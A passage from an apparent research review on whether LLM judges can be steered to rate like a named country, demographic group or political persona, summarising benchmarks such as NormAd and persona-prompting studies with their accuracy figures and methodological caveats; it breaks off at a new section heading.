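The judges in EVALUESTEER are now old, and the two strongest, GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, were smaller and cheaper models even at the time. Newer models may be much better at finding one relevant sentence among 200. GPT-4.1-Mini may also have had an advantage, because one OpenAI model wrote the answers and another filtered them, which may have left pairs that suit a judge from the same company.

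*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tests newer judges but measures something different. It starts with 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Gemini-3-Flash was also the most accurate judge, at 72 to 76 percent depending on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67 and 74 percent and GPT-5.1 between 65 and 71 percent.

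The top score of 76 percent is close to EVALUESTEER's 75 percent, but the two tests differ greatly. Ma and colleagues left the user's profile out of the prompt in their main test, because adding the raw profile made judges less accurate, so the judges had no assigned standpoint. They could still do better than chance because what one user wants often overlaps with what most people want. The suitable answers were also somewhat better in general quality, with human raters scoring them at least 4.89 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.30 and 4.55. The 76 percent shows how well general preferences predict a user's choice, but it is little evidence of whether newer judges can follow a profile. The finding that raw profiles reduce accuracy is more relevant, and fits the difficulty that EVALUESTEER's judges had with long lists of statements.

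The evidence is less encouraging for reward models than for prompted models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that the opinions reward models favour on controversial topics poorly match those of several demographic groups. Describing the target group in the prompt didn't reliably move the scores towards that group's views. This is unsurprising because most reward models never learn to use such a description. Their training examples contain a question and two answers, but nothing about the person asking.

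*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a different kind of training that can change this, in which a reward model learns to score new answers using examples of someone's choices. The model's accuracy generally rose as the number of examples grew from 1 to 64, while conventional reward models gained nothing from the same examples. The researchers then reversed the labels on tests of safety and helpfulness, so that the examples favoured the answers people had rejected. The more of these examples the new model received, the more it followed the reversed preferences.

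Reversed labels make every pair contested, so this is stronger evidence of steering than a rise in overall accuracy. But reversing a preference for helpful answers is simpler than learning a moral outlook, because the same rule applies to every pair, whereas a religious user may agree with the judge's defaults on medicine and disagree on marriage. The method also needs examples of choices between answers, which a survey profile doesn't contain.

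## Judges applying the norms of a named country

A judge given only a country's name has to supply that country's norms itself, whereas a survey profile can give it 200 statements about one person. If a developer asks for ratings of etiquette advice "for a user in Egypt", the judge has to supply what Egyptians consider polite, identify it as relevant to the case, and apply it over its own defaults.

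Most experiments test a simpler task, in which a model reads a short story about someone's conduct and decides whether that conduct is acceptable in a named country. A model that does this well may still rate other models' responses badly, but a model that doesn't know what would offend an Egyptian host can't tell good advice about visiting one from bad.

### The NormAd stories

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built *NormAd*, the best-known test of this kind, from rules of etiquette for 75 countries in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on community interviews. They used GPT-4 Turbo to turn the rules into 2,633 stories that don't mention a country. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The Egyptian rule is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance, so the correct answer for Egypt is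 that his conduct is not acceptable.

Each model judged the stories with three different amounts of context:

| Context | Example | Leading models, 2024 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | Egypt | 51–56% | Not tested |
| Country and abstract value | Egypt; appreciation for the host's effort | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Explicit rule | Leave a small amount of food on your plate | 71–88% | 95.6% |

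The human figures come from small samples. Two Indian graduate students judged 480 stories with the rule in front of them. For the middle row, students from India, China and South Korea each judged 12 stories about their own country. Nobody tested people with only the country name, so there is no human figure to compare with the lowest model scores.

Models did better on stories in which someone follows a norm than on those in which someone breaks one. Rao and colleagues suspect that models have a general tendency to agree, but default drift would produce the same pattern. Many of the violations, like Michael's clean plate, would be good manners somewhere else, so a model that fell back on its usual idea of politeness would accept them. It would also correctly accept most of the stories that follow the norm.

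### Where results stand now

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, ran a corrected set of 2,615 stories on seven models in November 2026. These are the results for the two strongest:

| Model and context | Follows the norm | Breaks the norm | Neutral | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, country | 97% | 62% | 1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6, country and value | 97% | 74% | 10% | 63% |
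| GPT-5.6, rule | 98% | 96% | 72% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, country | 96% | 91% | 0% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, country and value | 97% | 96% | 15% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rule | 96% | 97% | 84% | 93% |

When models are given only a country name, their overall scores are hardly better than in 2024, but the neutral stories make these scores misleading. Rao and colleagues labelled a story "neutral" when they had paired it with an irrelevant rule from a different part of the world. In one example, a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly. A model given only a country name doesn't have the rule, so it can't determine that the rule is irrelevant. Calling the guest's behaviour acceptable is then a sensible answer, but it counts as an error.

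Neutral stories make up 30 percent of the set. Given only the country name, Gemini 3.8 Flash judges about 94 percent of the remaining stories correctly, and GPT-5.6 about 80 percent. GPT-5.6 misses 38 percent of the violations. The accuracy gap between regions has also faded. In 2024 the best models did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones, but Singh and colleagues found only one marginal difference between regions.

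Naming the country doesn't always help. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) also used the *NormAd* stories, leaving out the neutral ones, and found that adding the country made Llama-3-8B more accurate but GPT-5 less accurate.

Models do much worse at judging how acceptable something is than at judging whether it breaks a rule. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) asked four models to estimate the average rating that people in each of 90 societies would give to 150 scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various settings. It compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The models understated the differences between societies, making them less than half their real size. They were also poor at telling which societies were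 stricter, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

The survey's respondents were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 about students barely improved its estimates. The results probably differ from those of *NormAd* because the source material differs. An etiquette guide records customs that visitors find distinctive, and people often write about those. Fewer people write about how Algerians and Saudis differ over everyday conduct, and none of the four models recovered the differences the survey found between the two countries.

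When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. But the models' ratings were not especially close to those that Americans gave when surveyed.

### Knowing a norm and applying it

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compared naming a country in the prompt, which tests what a model knows, with stating the country's norm, which tests whether the model will apply what it is told. The study used 9,261 situations based on the Cultural Atlas. Three open models chose between two actions, one of which fitted the documented norm. In one condition, the prompt stated the opposite of the real norm.

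| Information given | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 70% | 78% | 76% |
| Country | 76% | 84% | 87% |
| Country and true norm | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Country and false norm | 36% | 29% | 44% |

The first row shows the models' defaults, which are already right in most cases. Naming the country removed a net 19 percent of Llama's errors, 27 percent of Gemma's and 47 percent of Qwen's. Adding the true norm raised those figures to between 78 and 93 percent.

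The country name is still worth including. When the models were given a true norm without a country, their free-form advice fitted the norm 76 to 82 percent of the time, and adding the country raised this to 93 to 96 percent. Almost all the gain came from norms that contradict the models' defaults. The models apparently follow these norms more readily when they know where they hold.

A judge that applies whatever norm the prompt states can be misled by a false one. Even where a model had given the right advice from the country name alone, it often abandoned that advice when the prompt stated the opposite norm. Llama kept to it in 26 percent of cases, Gemma in 24 percent and Qwen in 52 percent. The models gave correct advice less often when the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, and more often when the user expressed doubt about the norm.

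Small models also have trouble deciding whether a rule is relevant. Singh and colleagues asked only whether a stated rule applied to a story, which should not depend on whether the character obeys it. On average, five small open models answered "does not apply" 38 points more often when the character broke the rule. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no such gap. A small judge given a written list of principles could therefore ignore a principle in exactly the cases that violate it.

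Some researchers give their judges the norm in writing. Arif and colleagues had two judges compare the models' advice with the documented norm, and the judges agreed with human labels about 86 percent of the time. In *VideoNorms* (2025), a GPT-5 judge compared models' answers with a reference norm, and experts found fault with 5 of its 100 American ratings and 6 of its 100 Chinese ones. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) describes a judge that rates answers to children's questions using written rules for each country, after the researchers check those rules against universal child-safety requirements. The agreement figures show that judges can compare an answer with a norm they are given, but don't show whether the judges already knew the norm.

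### Judges compared with raters from different places

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested judges given only a national persona. Five American and five Chinese raters scored 626 images of food, fashion and architecture from 1 to 5 on questions of taste and plausibility. One theme was convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and Chinese people with fresh meals. Each panel was fairly consistent, but the two panels' ratings correlated at −0.12.

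Six judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated the same images. When the persona matched an image's culture, their average error against that culture's panel fell from 1.09 to 0.81 points. But they rarely gave low scores. The American panel scored 213 images at 2 or below, and the judges went that low in only 10 to 24 percent of their ratings of those images. The most effective American persona raised this to between 22 and 27 percent. On Chinese images, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese panel even when told to rate as Americans. Lee and colleagues had chosen many images to divide the panels, and the Chinese panel was usually the more lenient, so much of this lean toward the Chinese panel may just reflect the judges' tendency to avoid low scores.

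*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* ran a smaller check before choosing Gemini-3-Flash to label its simulated people's values. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and two human annotators from different regions of the World Values Survey's cultural map labelled the same 40 conversations. Agreement with the humans, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), was 0.41 for Gemini and 0.10 for GPT-5.2. Gemini's agreement with the two annotators separately was 0.67 and 0.35.

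The researchers conclude that Gemini leaned towards one annotator's reading rather than falling midway between the two. That is fair for these 40 conversations, but two annotators are too few to show that Gemini favours a culture. With one person from each region, a cultural difference can't be distinguished from a difference in care, temperament or understanding of the instructions. The paper also doesn't report how well the annotators agreed with each other, so 0.35 might be about the level at which two people agree on this task. The sample is also small. If alpha behaves roughly like an ordinary correlation, the 95 percent ranges for the two annotators are about 0.45 to 0.81 and 0.04 to 0.60, which overlap.

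GPT-5.2's low score matters more in practice because the study's results might have been quite different with that model as the judge. The researchers treat their percentages as approximate.

### Disagreement within a country

One objection to all these tests is that a country has no single value system. Rao and colleagues accept that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant view in each country. Some tests use even broader labels. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) groups Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan under "Arabic".

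Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States situations in which a local norm conflicts with someone's preference, such as whether to wait for an Indian host to begin eating or start while the food is hot. People agreed with one another least about situations set in their own country. Outsiders may agree more because they know only the simple version of the norm found in etiquette guides.

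The objection is stronger for some subjects than for others, and cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, can help identify which. Researchers measure how closely each pair of respondents' answers correlate. If one underlying pattern explains much of the agreement, the group probably shares a set of answers, which the researchers estimate by giving more weight to people who fit the pattern. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied this method to survey answers from ten countries and to answers that ten models gave on those countries' behalf. The models agreed with each other more than the people did on both religious and economic values, but their shared answers matched the people's on 80 to 100 percent of religious questions and only about 30 percent of economic ones. The study measured agreement between models, so it doesn't show how confident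 any one judge would be.

A faithful judge can apply a country's shared answer when one exists. When people in the country are divided, the right behaviour depends on what the ratings are for. A judge rating for one user needs to know more about that user than their nationality. If the ratings are meant to represent the country, the judge should report the division, for example that about 60 percent would prefer the first answer. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of raters separately, and a developer could also keep the groups separate in training data.

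It also matters whether the judge is asked what people consider proper or what they would like. Borah and colleagues asked both questions, and the answers differed somewhat in every country. For example, most people might agree that a guest should wait for the host before eating, even if many would rather start. A judge told only to "apply Indian norms" has been asked what people consider proper, but a developer training an assistant to please Indian users may want to know what they would like.

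Reporting how divided people are is harder than picking the majority's answer. Borah and colleagues found that models often chose the majority's option but were poor at identifying which situations people found contentious. The highest correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was 0.24. For now, a developer who wants ratings that reflect a country's disagreements would have to get the proportions from its people rather than from the judge.

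## Judges told to rate as a demographic group

A developer who wants ratings that reflect only part of a country's population can tell a judge to answer as someone of a particular race, gender, age group or level of education. Researchers call this sociodemographic prompting. Typically, the developer tells the judge that it is, say, a Black woman aged 35 to 39 and then asks it how offensive a comment is. As when it is given only a country name, the judge has to supply everything else about how the group rates.

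### Early experiments

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested 17 models on seven datasets covering toxic language, hate speech, stance and sentiment. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt changed more than 80 percent of a model's labels in extreme cases. Profiles raised accuracy by up to 8 points, but the results varied widely with the model and the wording of the prompt. The researchers had no information about the real raters for five of the datasets, so they used profiles from another dataset. Gains on those five therefore can't show that a judge had learned to rate like people with the assigned profile.

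*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' ratings of the offensiveness and politeness of texts with ratings from a representative sample of Americans. When the prompt named no demographic group, the models' ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Naming the group had no consistent effect. For Black raters, it improved GPT-3.5's predictions of offensiveness scores and made no difference to GPT-4's, but it made both models worse at predicting politeness scores.

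Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, gave GPT-4o and Claude either a demographic profile or, as a control, a placebo profile listing a height, star sign, house number and favourite colour. If a house number changes the ratings as much as a race does, the change can't be attributed to race. The study found notable effects of gender, race and age.

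### Scoring a judge against a group

Occhipinti and colleagues measured the effect of profiles separately for each group, using 23 downloadable models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each profile named one or two of a rater's gender, age, race and education. The 7,210 texts were 1,992 tweets rated for intimacy, 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and 3,718 workplace emails rated for politeness. In total, 971 people gave 43,402 ratings on five-point scales. The texts and ratings are part of a larger collection from *Beyond Demographics* (2025).

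The researchers compared the probabilities that a judge gave to the five ratings with the share of the group that chose each one. Their measure, Earth Mover's Distance, treats the probabilities as piles of earth and counts how much earth has to move, and how many points along the scale, to turn one set of piles into the other:

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

Here P₁ is the judge's probability of giving the lowest rating, P₂ is its probability of giving one of the two lowest, and so on. The Q values are the corresponding probabilities for the group. The largest possible EMD is 4, so the similarity score, 1 − EMD/4, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The conditioning effect is the similarity score with a profile minus the score without one.

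The Reddit comment that four men and four women rated makes a small example. Two of the men chose the second point on the scale and two chose the third. These are the cumulative shares for the men and for Llama 70B:

| | Point 1 | Up to point 2 | Up to point 3 | Up to point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge without a profile | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Judge with a male profile | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

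Without a profile, the distance is 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, and the similarity is 0.76. With the male profile, the distance falls to 0.35 and the similarity rises to 0.91. The conditioning effect is about +0.155, a large improvement.

The women's ratings show a weakness in the similarity score. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest, for an average of 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. The female profile cut the judge's average from 0.62 to 0.05, so its ratings went from too high to much too low. The similarity score still rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. A judge that ignored the comment and gave every rating a 20 percent chance would have scored 0.85.

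Because the score can favour spread-out predictions in this way, Occhipinti and colleagues also measured mode accuracy, which is how often a judge's most probable rating was the group's most common one. Spreading probability across more ratings doesn't improve mode accuracy.

### Whom the judges match by default

Without a profile, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. On average, similarity to White raters exceeded similarity to Black raters by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. The exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable because there were more White raters per text, but with one rater per group, every instruction-tuned model still matched White raters better than Black ones.

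Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to college-educated raters. For instruction-tuned models, that result depends heavily on the politeness task, where all 12 were closest to college graduates. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 were closest to people with a high-school education or less. The models matched men and women about equally well. By age, base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

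Other kinds of judge can have different defaults. Elle compared seven reward models with respondents to American opinion surveys and found the closest match with Southerners who had less formal education. A judge's default group may be different for survey opinions than for the offensiveness of comments.

### Which groups gain and which lose

Demographic profiles moved instruction-tuned judges' ratings closer to those of White raters, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They moved the ratings further from those of Asian raters, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black raters, for whom the average effect was −0.033. A developer who adds "you are Black" to the prompt to better represent Black users would, on average, get ratings that represent them less well.

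Most of the harm from telling judges to rate as a demographic group was in offensiveness ratings. The effect there was −0.074 for Black raters, about −0.035 for both Asian raters and women, and −0.087 for Black women, the largest loss in the experiment. A loss of 0.074 is equivalent to moving 30 percent of the judge's probability one point further from the group's ratings. The only reliable loss on intimacy was −0.018, for Black raters, and no minority group had a loss on politeness.

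Refusals don't explain these losses, because adding a profile changed the share of probability on the answer letters by less than 0.0001 on offensiveness.

Occhipinti and colleagues say that demographic profiles help judges match the ratings of majority groups and make them worse at matching those of minority groups. This fits the results for race well, but not those for the other characteristics. By default, the judges matched women's ratings as well as men's, but the female profile made the match worse. The judges matched the ratings of people with a high-school education less well overall than those of college graduates, but profiles improved the match for both groups.

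The gains also depend on the wording. The researchers repeated the experiment with an interview format from *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), in which the judge's side of the conversation states the profile in the first person. The effect on instruction-tuned judges fell by 0.020 on average and was negative for all 16 groups, including White raters and men. The earlier gains for White raters therefore disappeared, and the effect for Black raters was negative in both formats.

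### Evidence of caricature

A judge's similarity to a group can fall even when the judge isn't caricaturing that group. Suppose a judge rates comments 0.10 higher than people in general do. Black raters' scores are 0.052 above the general average, so the judge starts 0.048 above Black raters. If a profile correctly raised the judge's ratings by 0.052, the judge would end up 0.10 above Black raters, and its similarity to them would probably fall. Something like this may have happened with the profile of a Black man. It raised offensiveness ratings by 0.063, almost exactly the real difference of 0.061, but the judges still became less similar to Black men.

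The size of the shift is better evidence. The Black profile raised instruction-tuned judges' offensiveness ratings by about 1.5 times as much as it should have, and the female profile raised them even though women's ratings hardly differ from other raters'. For Black women, the judges' ratings shifted by 0.104, when the real difference was 0.061. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile triggers an expectation that the group will take more offence.

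It's possible that any profile pushes the ratings up or down, whoever it describes. The experiment had no placebo profiles to test this, but comparing two demographic profiles with each other removes any push they share. The published averages give these differences:

| Comparison | People | Base judges | Instruction-tuned judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
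| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |

When rating offensiveness, instruction-tuned judges still overstate the difference between Black and White raters by about half, and they still show a difference between women and men that human raters don't. When rating intimacy, they reproduce the difference between Black and White raters almost exactly and understate the one between women and men. At least in these three tasks, the judges exaggerate group differences mainly on offensiveness.

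Black raters score emails as slightly more polite than White raters do, but judges given a Black profile score them as less polite than judges given a White profile do. The White profile raised instruction-tuned judges' ratings by 0.051, although White raters hardly differ from the average, while the Black profile barely raised them. Politeness is nevertheless the task on which profiles appeared to do no harm to minority groups, because the judges underrated politeness without a profile and almost any rise brought their ratings closer to every group's. Across judges and profiles, larger rises went with larger gains in similarity to the group (a correlation of 0.75), whether or not the rise reflected how the group rates.

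Chen and colleagues found stronger exaggeration when models answered survey questions on people's behalf. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. (Judges have political stereotypes of their own, which belong with judges told to be liberal or conservative.)

### Base models and instruction tuning

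The 23 models include 11 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Both versions have the same size, design and pretraining, so differences between them should come from the later training. Averaged over the three tasks, profiles brought the base models closer to every group, but brought the instruction-tuned versions closer to some groups and further from others. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the uneven effect.

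Base models spread their probability much more evenly over the five ratings, which the similarity score can reward. But this may not explain why they do well, because profiles helped them more under mode accuracy (0.032) than under the similarity score (0.014), and the benefit under mode accuracy was positive for 10 of the 11 models.

Some of the base models' gains, though, came from correcting a general bias rather than from representing each group faithfully. Without a demographic profile, they rated comments as too offensive, and most profiles lowered their ratings, which improved accuracy regardless of the group. They came close to the real difference between Black and White raters on offensiveness but captured less than half of the difference on intimacy. Base models also got plain text while instruction-tuned models got a chat format, so the two versions of a model didn't receive identical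 prompts.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give more direct evidence that later training can make a model harder to steer. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, in questions about everyday decisions. Before this training, the models could choose the answer that fitted whichever side the prompt asked for. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt asked for the other.

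The models were also losing the ability to recognise which answer expressed the other side's view. The researchers then trained the final Llama models to identify the answer that matched each side. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while the models largely kept their trained default. The two tasks used similar prompts, so some of the recovery may come from practice at a closely related task.

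These experiments show that one-sided training can reduce steerability, but ordinary instruction tuning mixes many goals and isn't one-sided in the same way. The failures also differ, because Dierking and colleagues' models ignored the instruction, which is default drift, whereas the instruction-tuned judges changed their ratings too much when told to rate comments as a Black person. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that safety training teaches models to associate minority identities with offence, so naming one leads them to rate a comment as more offensive.

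### Why larger models weren't easier to steer

A judge can misjudge the text, which makes it wrong for every group, or it can miss how one group differs from the others. Greater size and instruction tuning seem to reduce only the first kind of error. Among instruction-tuned models, similarity to human raters rose strongly with size (a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of parameter count). Across all 23 models, the benefit from adding a profile was almost unrelated to size (a correlation of 0.016).

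Without profiles, instruction-tuned judges were also 0.077 more similar to human raters than base models were. A developer choosing a judge by its overall agreement with people would therefore pick a large instruction-tuned model, but overall agreement is weak evidence of how well a judge can represent a particular group. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so today's strongest models may behave differently.

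### Do profiles help when ratings are averaged?

Newer results are more mixed. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of up to nine characteristics on five smaller open models. The best results usually came from one to three characteristics, and the full list was never the best prompt. Chance explains part of this pattern. Eight characteristics make 28 possible pairs but only one full list, and the best of 28 prompts will tend to beat a single prompt even if the characteristics carry no information.

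On politeness, four of the five models agreed best with people when given no profile. Occhipinti and colleagues found gains on politeness using emails from the same source, so those gains don't carry over reliably to other models, prompts and measures.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, make the best case for demographic profiles. They point out that much of the variation in individual ratings can't be predicted from any profile. Averaging over *n* people divides the variance of this noise by *n*, so a small group difference may become visible only in the average. In their tests on three offensiveness datasets, profiles hardly changed prompted models' accuracy on individual raters, which stayed at about 59 percent, but reduced the mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.230 for groups and from 0.191 to 0.132 for the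 whole population.

That improvement doesn't contradict the losses for Black raters, because a gain averaged over all groups can hide a loss for one of them. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to the groups. A model that can't tell raters apart tends to give them all the same yes-or-no answer, so its share of yes answers is near 0 or 100 percent. Different profiles make its answers vary, which brings that share closer to that of a divided population even if the model assigns the answers to the wrong people. Placebo profiles would show how much of the gain comes from this variation alone.

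Wang and colleagues test group differences directly by asking each model whether a rater would find the text more or less offensive than most people would. Models given only the rater's profile nearly always answered "no difference". When they first reasoned about how the text might affect someone with that profile, they were better at identifying which groups tend to take more offence. Prompted models could also detect when a particular text would affect a group unusually, but they beat chance by less than 4 percentage points.

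### Identity as a stand-in for values

Occhipinti and colleagues tested three tasks in English, using tweets, comments and emails rather than models' responses. They dropped Hispanic and non-binary raters because there were too few, and limited profiles to two characteristics for the same reason. Even so, the estimates for Black women depend on very few people at a time. The data are public, so some models may have seen them in training, which would make the judges look more faithful than they are.

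Demographic identity itself only roughly predicts how someone rates. In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues used, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2 percent of the disagreement among people rating the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) found that the difficulty of a text and a rater's general sensitivity affected how closely models matched people more than demographics did.

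Even a perfectly faithful judge would therefore gain little from knowing one rater's race. For estimating a group's average rating, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* recommends correcting the model's estimates with people's ratings, and collecting more of those ratings from the groups the model represents worst. For an individual, past ratings or stated values are a better guide than demographics. The ratings in these experiments also concern tone and offence, so a judge could reproduce Black women's offensiveness ratings exactly and still be unable to predict which advice on forgiveness or abortion a particular Black woman would prefer.

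## Judges told to be liberal or conservative

A political label reveals more about a person's values than their race or age does. If a judge is told to rate answers about taxes or abortion "as a conservative", the label suggests which answers to favour. But each label covers people with very different views, and a judge may ignore the label or exaggerate the views associated with it.

Most researchers who study political personas tell a model to be a liberal or a conservative and then have it answer a survey question or write a statement, rather than rate something. Results from one task may not carry over to another. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, compared the side models took on survey questions with the side they could more reliably write for. The two matched only 51.5 percent of the time, about what chance would produce.

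### Labels and descriptions

In an early experiment on opinions, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (*I Am Not Them*, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 six statements they classed as liberal and six they classed as conservative, such as that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The model rated each statement on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−3) to "strongly agree" (3). The researchers asked about each statement 100 times and averaged the answers, so a positive score means the model mostly agreed.

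With no persona, the model scored 2.15 on the liberal statements and −1.52 on the conservative ones. The researchers then used the label "You are a Republican", a description of Republican views, or both. Each cell gives the liberal score and then the conservative score:

| Description in the prompt | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15, −1.52 | 0.83, 0.22 |
| Fewer government services, more free market | 2.39, −1.56 | 0.36, 0.19 |
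| Dictionary definition: tradition, social stability, smaller government | 0.83, −0.68 | −0.85, 1.15 |
| Less welfare, more promotion of US interests abroad | 1.39, −0.96 | −1.05, −0.06 |

With the label alone, the model's answers became much more conservative, but it still agreed more with the liberal statements than with the conservative ones. The dictionary definition alone also weakened the model's liberal answers without reversing them. The model agreed with the conservative statements and disagreed with the liberal ones only when it was given both the label and the definition.

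The free-market description did nothing without the label, perhaps because it covers only economics. Several statements concern marijuana, abortion and homosexuality, and someone can support both free markets and legal marijuana. The scoring may also hide some of the description's effect. The list of liberal statements includes "The rich are too highly taxed", which a supporter of free markets is more likely to accept than a liberal is. If the researchers scored the statement as listed, the small rise from 2.15 to 2.39 could be a sign that the description worked.

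Dong and colleagues suggest that a Republican persona can neutralise a model's liberal bias, because it brings the averages closer to zero. But extreme answers in opposite directions can also average to zero. When they repeated the test of the labelled free-market persona with the model's randomness turned off, the answers to the conservative statements had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. On this scale, that is possible only if half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree". A judge that answered this way would apply strongly conservative standards to some questions and strongly liberal ones to others.

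The study also concludes that personas reject the other side's values more than they embrace their own. The free-market Republican persona hardly shows this, since its score for liberal statements fell by 1.79 points and its score for conservative statements rose by almost as much, 1.71. The corresponding Democratic persona agreed less with conservative statements but no more with liberal ones. However, GPT-3.5 already agreed with liberal statements so strongly that this score had little room to rise.

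The study used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and it has no answers from real Republicans. It shows that the wording of a political persona can matter a great deal, but not which wording is most faithful.

### Judging hate speech from the left and the right

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested models as raters. The models read posts and memes and decided whether a given persona would consider them hate speech. The texts came from people rather than models, but the task resembles the harmlessness ratings that developers use as AI feedback.

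The researchers started with 200,000 short synthetic descriptions of people. Six open models each took the Political Compass Test once as every person described. The test's 62 questions place people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers kept the descriptions that produced the most extreme results, taking 100 from each corner of the two-axis map and 200 from each end of the economic axis.

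A persona is therefore classed as left or right by how the model answered the test, and its description may have little to do with politics. One libertarian-left persona is a socialist who thinks free trade increases inequality, but another is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. With a description like the second, the model has to guess the person's politics and then how someone with those politics would react to a post.

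On 10,000 statements about groups such as women, Muslims and Black people, personas changed the three text models' average accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. They had a clearer effect on how readily the models flagged statements as hate speech. With a libertarian-left persona, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7 percent of the statements, compared with 31.5 percent with an authoritarian-right one. All six models, including the three that judged memes, flagged more with the libertarian-left persona.

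The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups, all of which the dataset labels as hateful. The table shows the percentage that each model flagged when it judged as personas from the economic left and right:

| Group attacked | Llama 8B, left | Llama 8B, right | Qwen 32B, left | Qwen 32B, right | Llama 70B, left | Llama 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66 | 48 | 54 | 37 | 70 | 51 |
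| Communists | 65 | 43 | 51 | 39 | 69 | 55 |
| Democrats | 55 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 65 | 49 |
| Left-wingers | 61 | 42 | 48 | 35 | 61 | 41 |
| Right-wingers | 57 | 43 | 44 | 50 | 63 | 76 |
| Republicans | 51 | 41 | 45 | 51 | 56 | 68 |
| Conservatives | 56 | 42 | 43 | 51 | 54 | 62 |

In Llama 8B, left personas flagged more posts than right personas did, whichever group the posts attacked. In the two larger models, personas on each side more readily flagged attacks on their own side. Civelli and colleagues suggest that this defensiveness grows with model size, but the evidence is thin because only the two Llama models come from the same family. Llama 8B also shows the same pattern slightly, since its left personas' lead averages 18 points for attacks on the left and 13 for attacks on the right.

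Personas on the same side often disagreed too. With Llama 70B, at least one persona dissented on 96 percent of the political posts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), averaged 0.58 between personas with the same ideology and 0.41 between personas with different ones. Two developers who word a "conservative" persona differently may therefore get quite different ratings.

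### Whether real partisans rate this way

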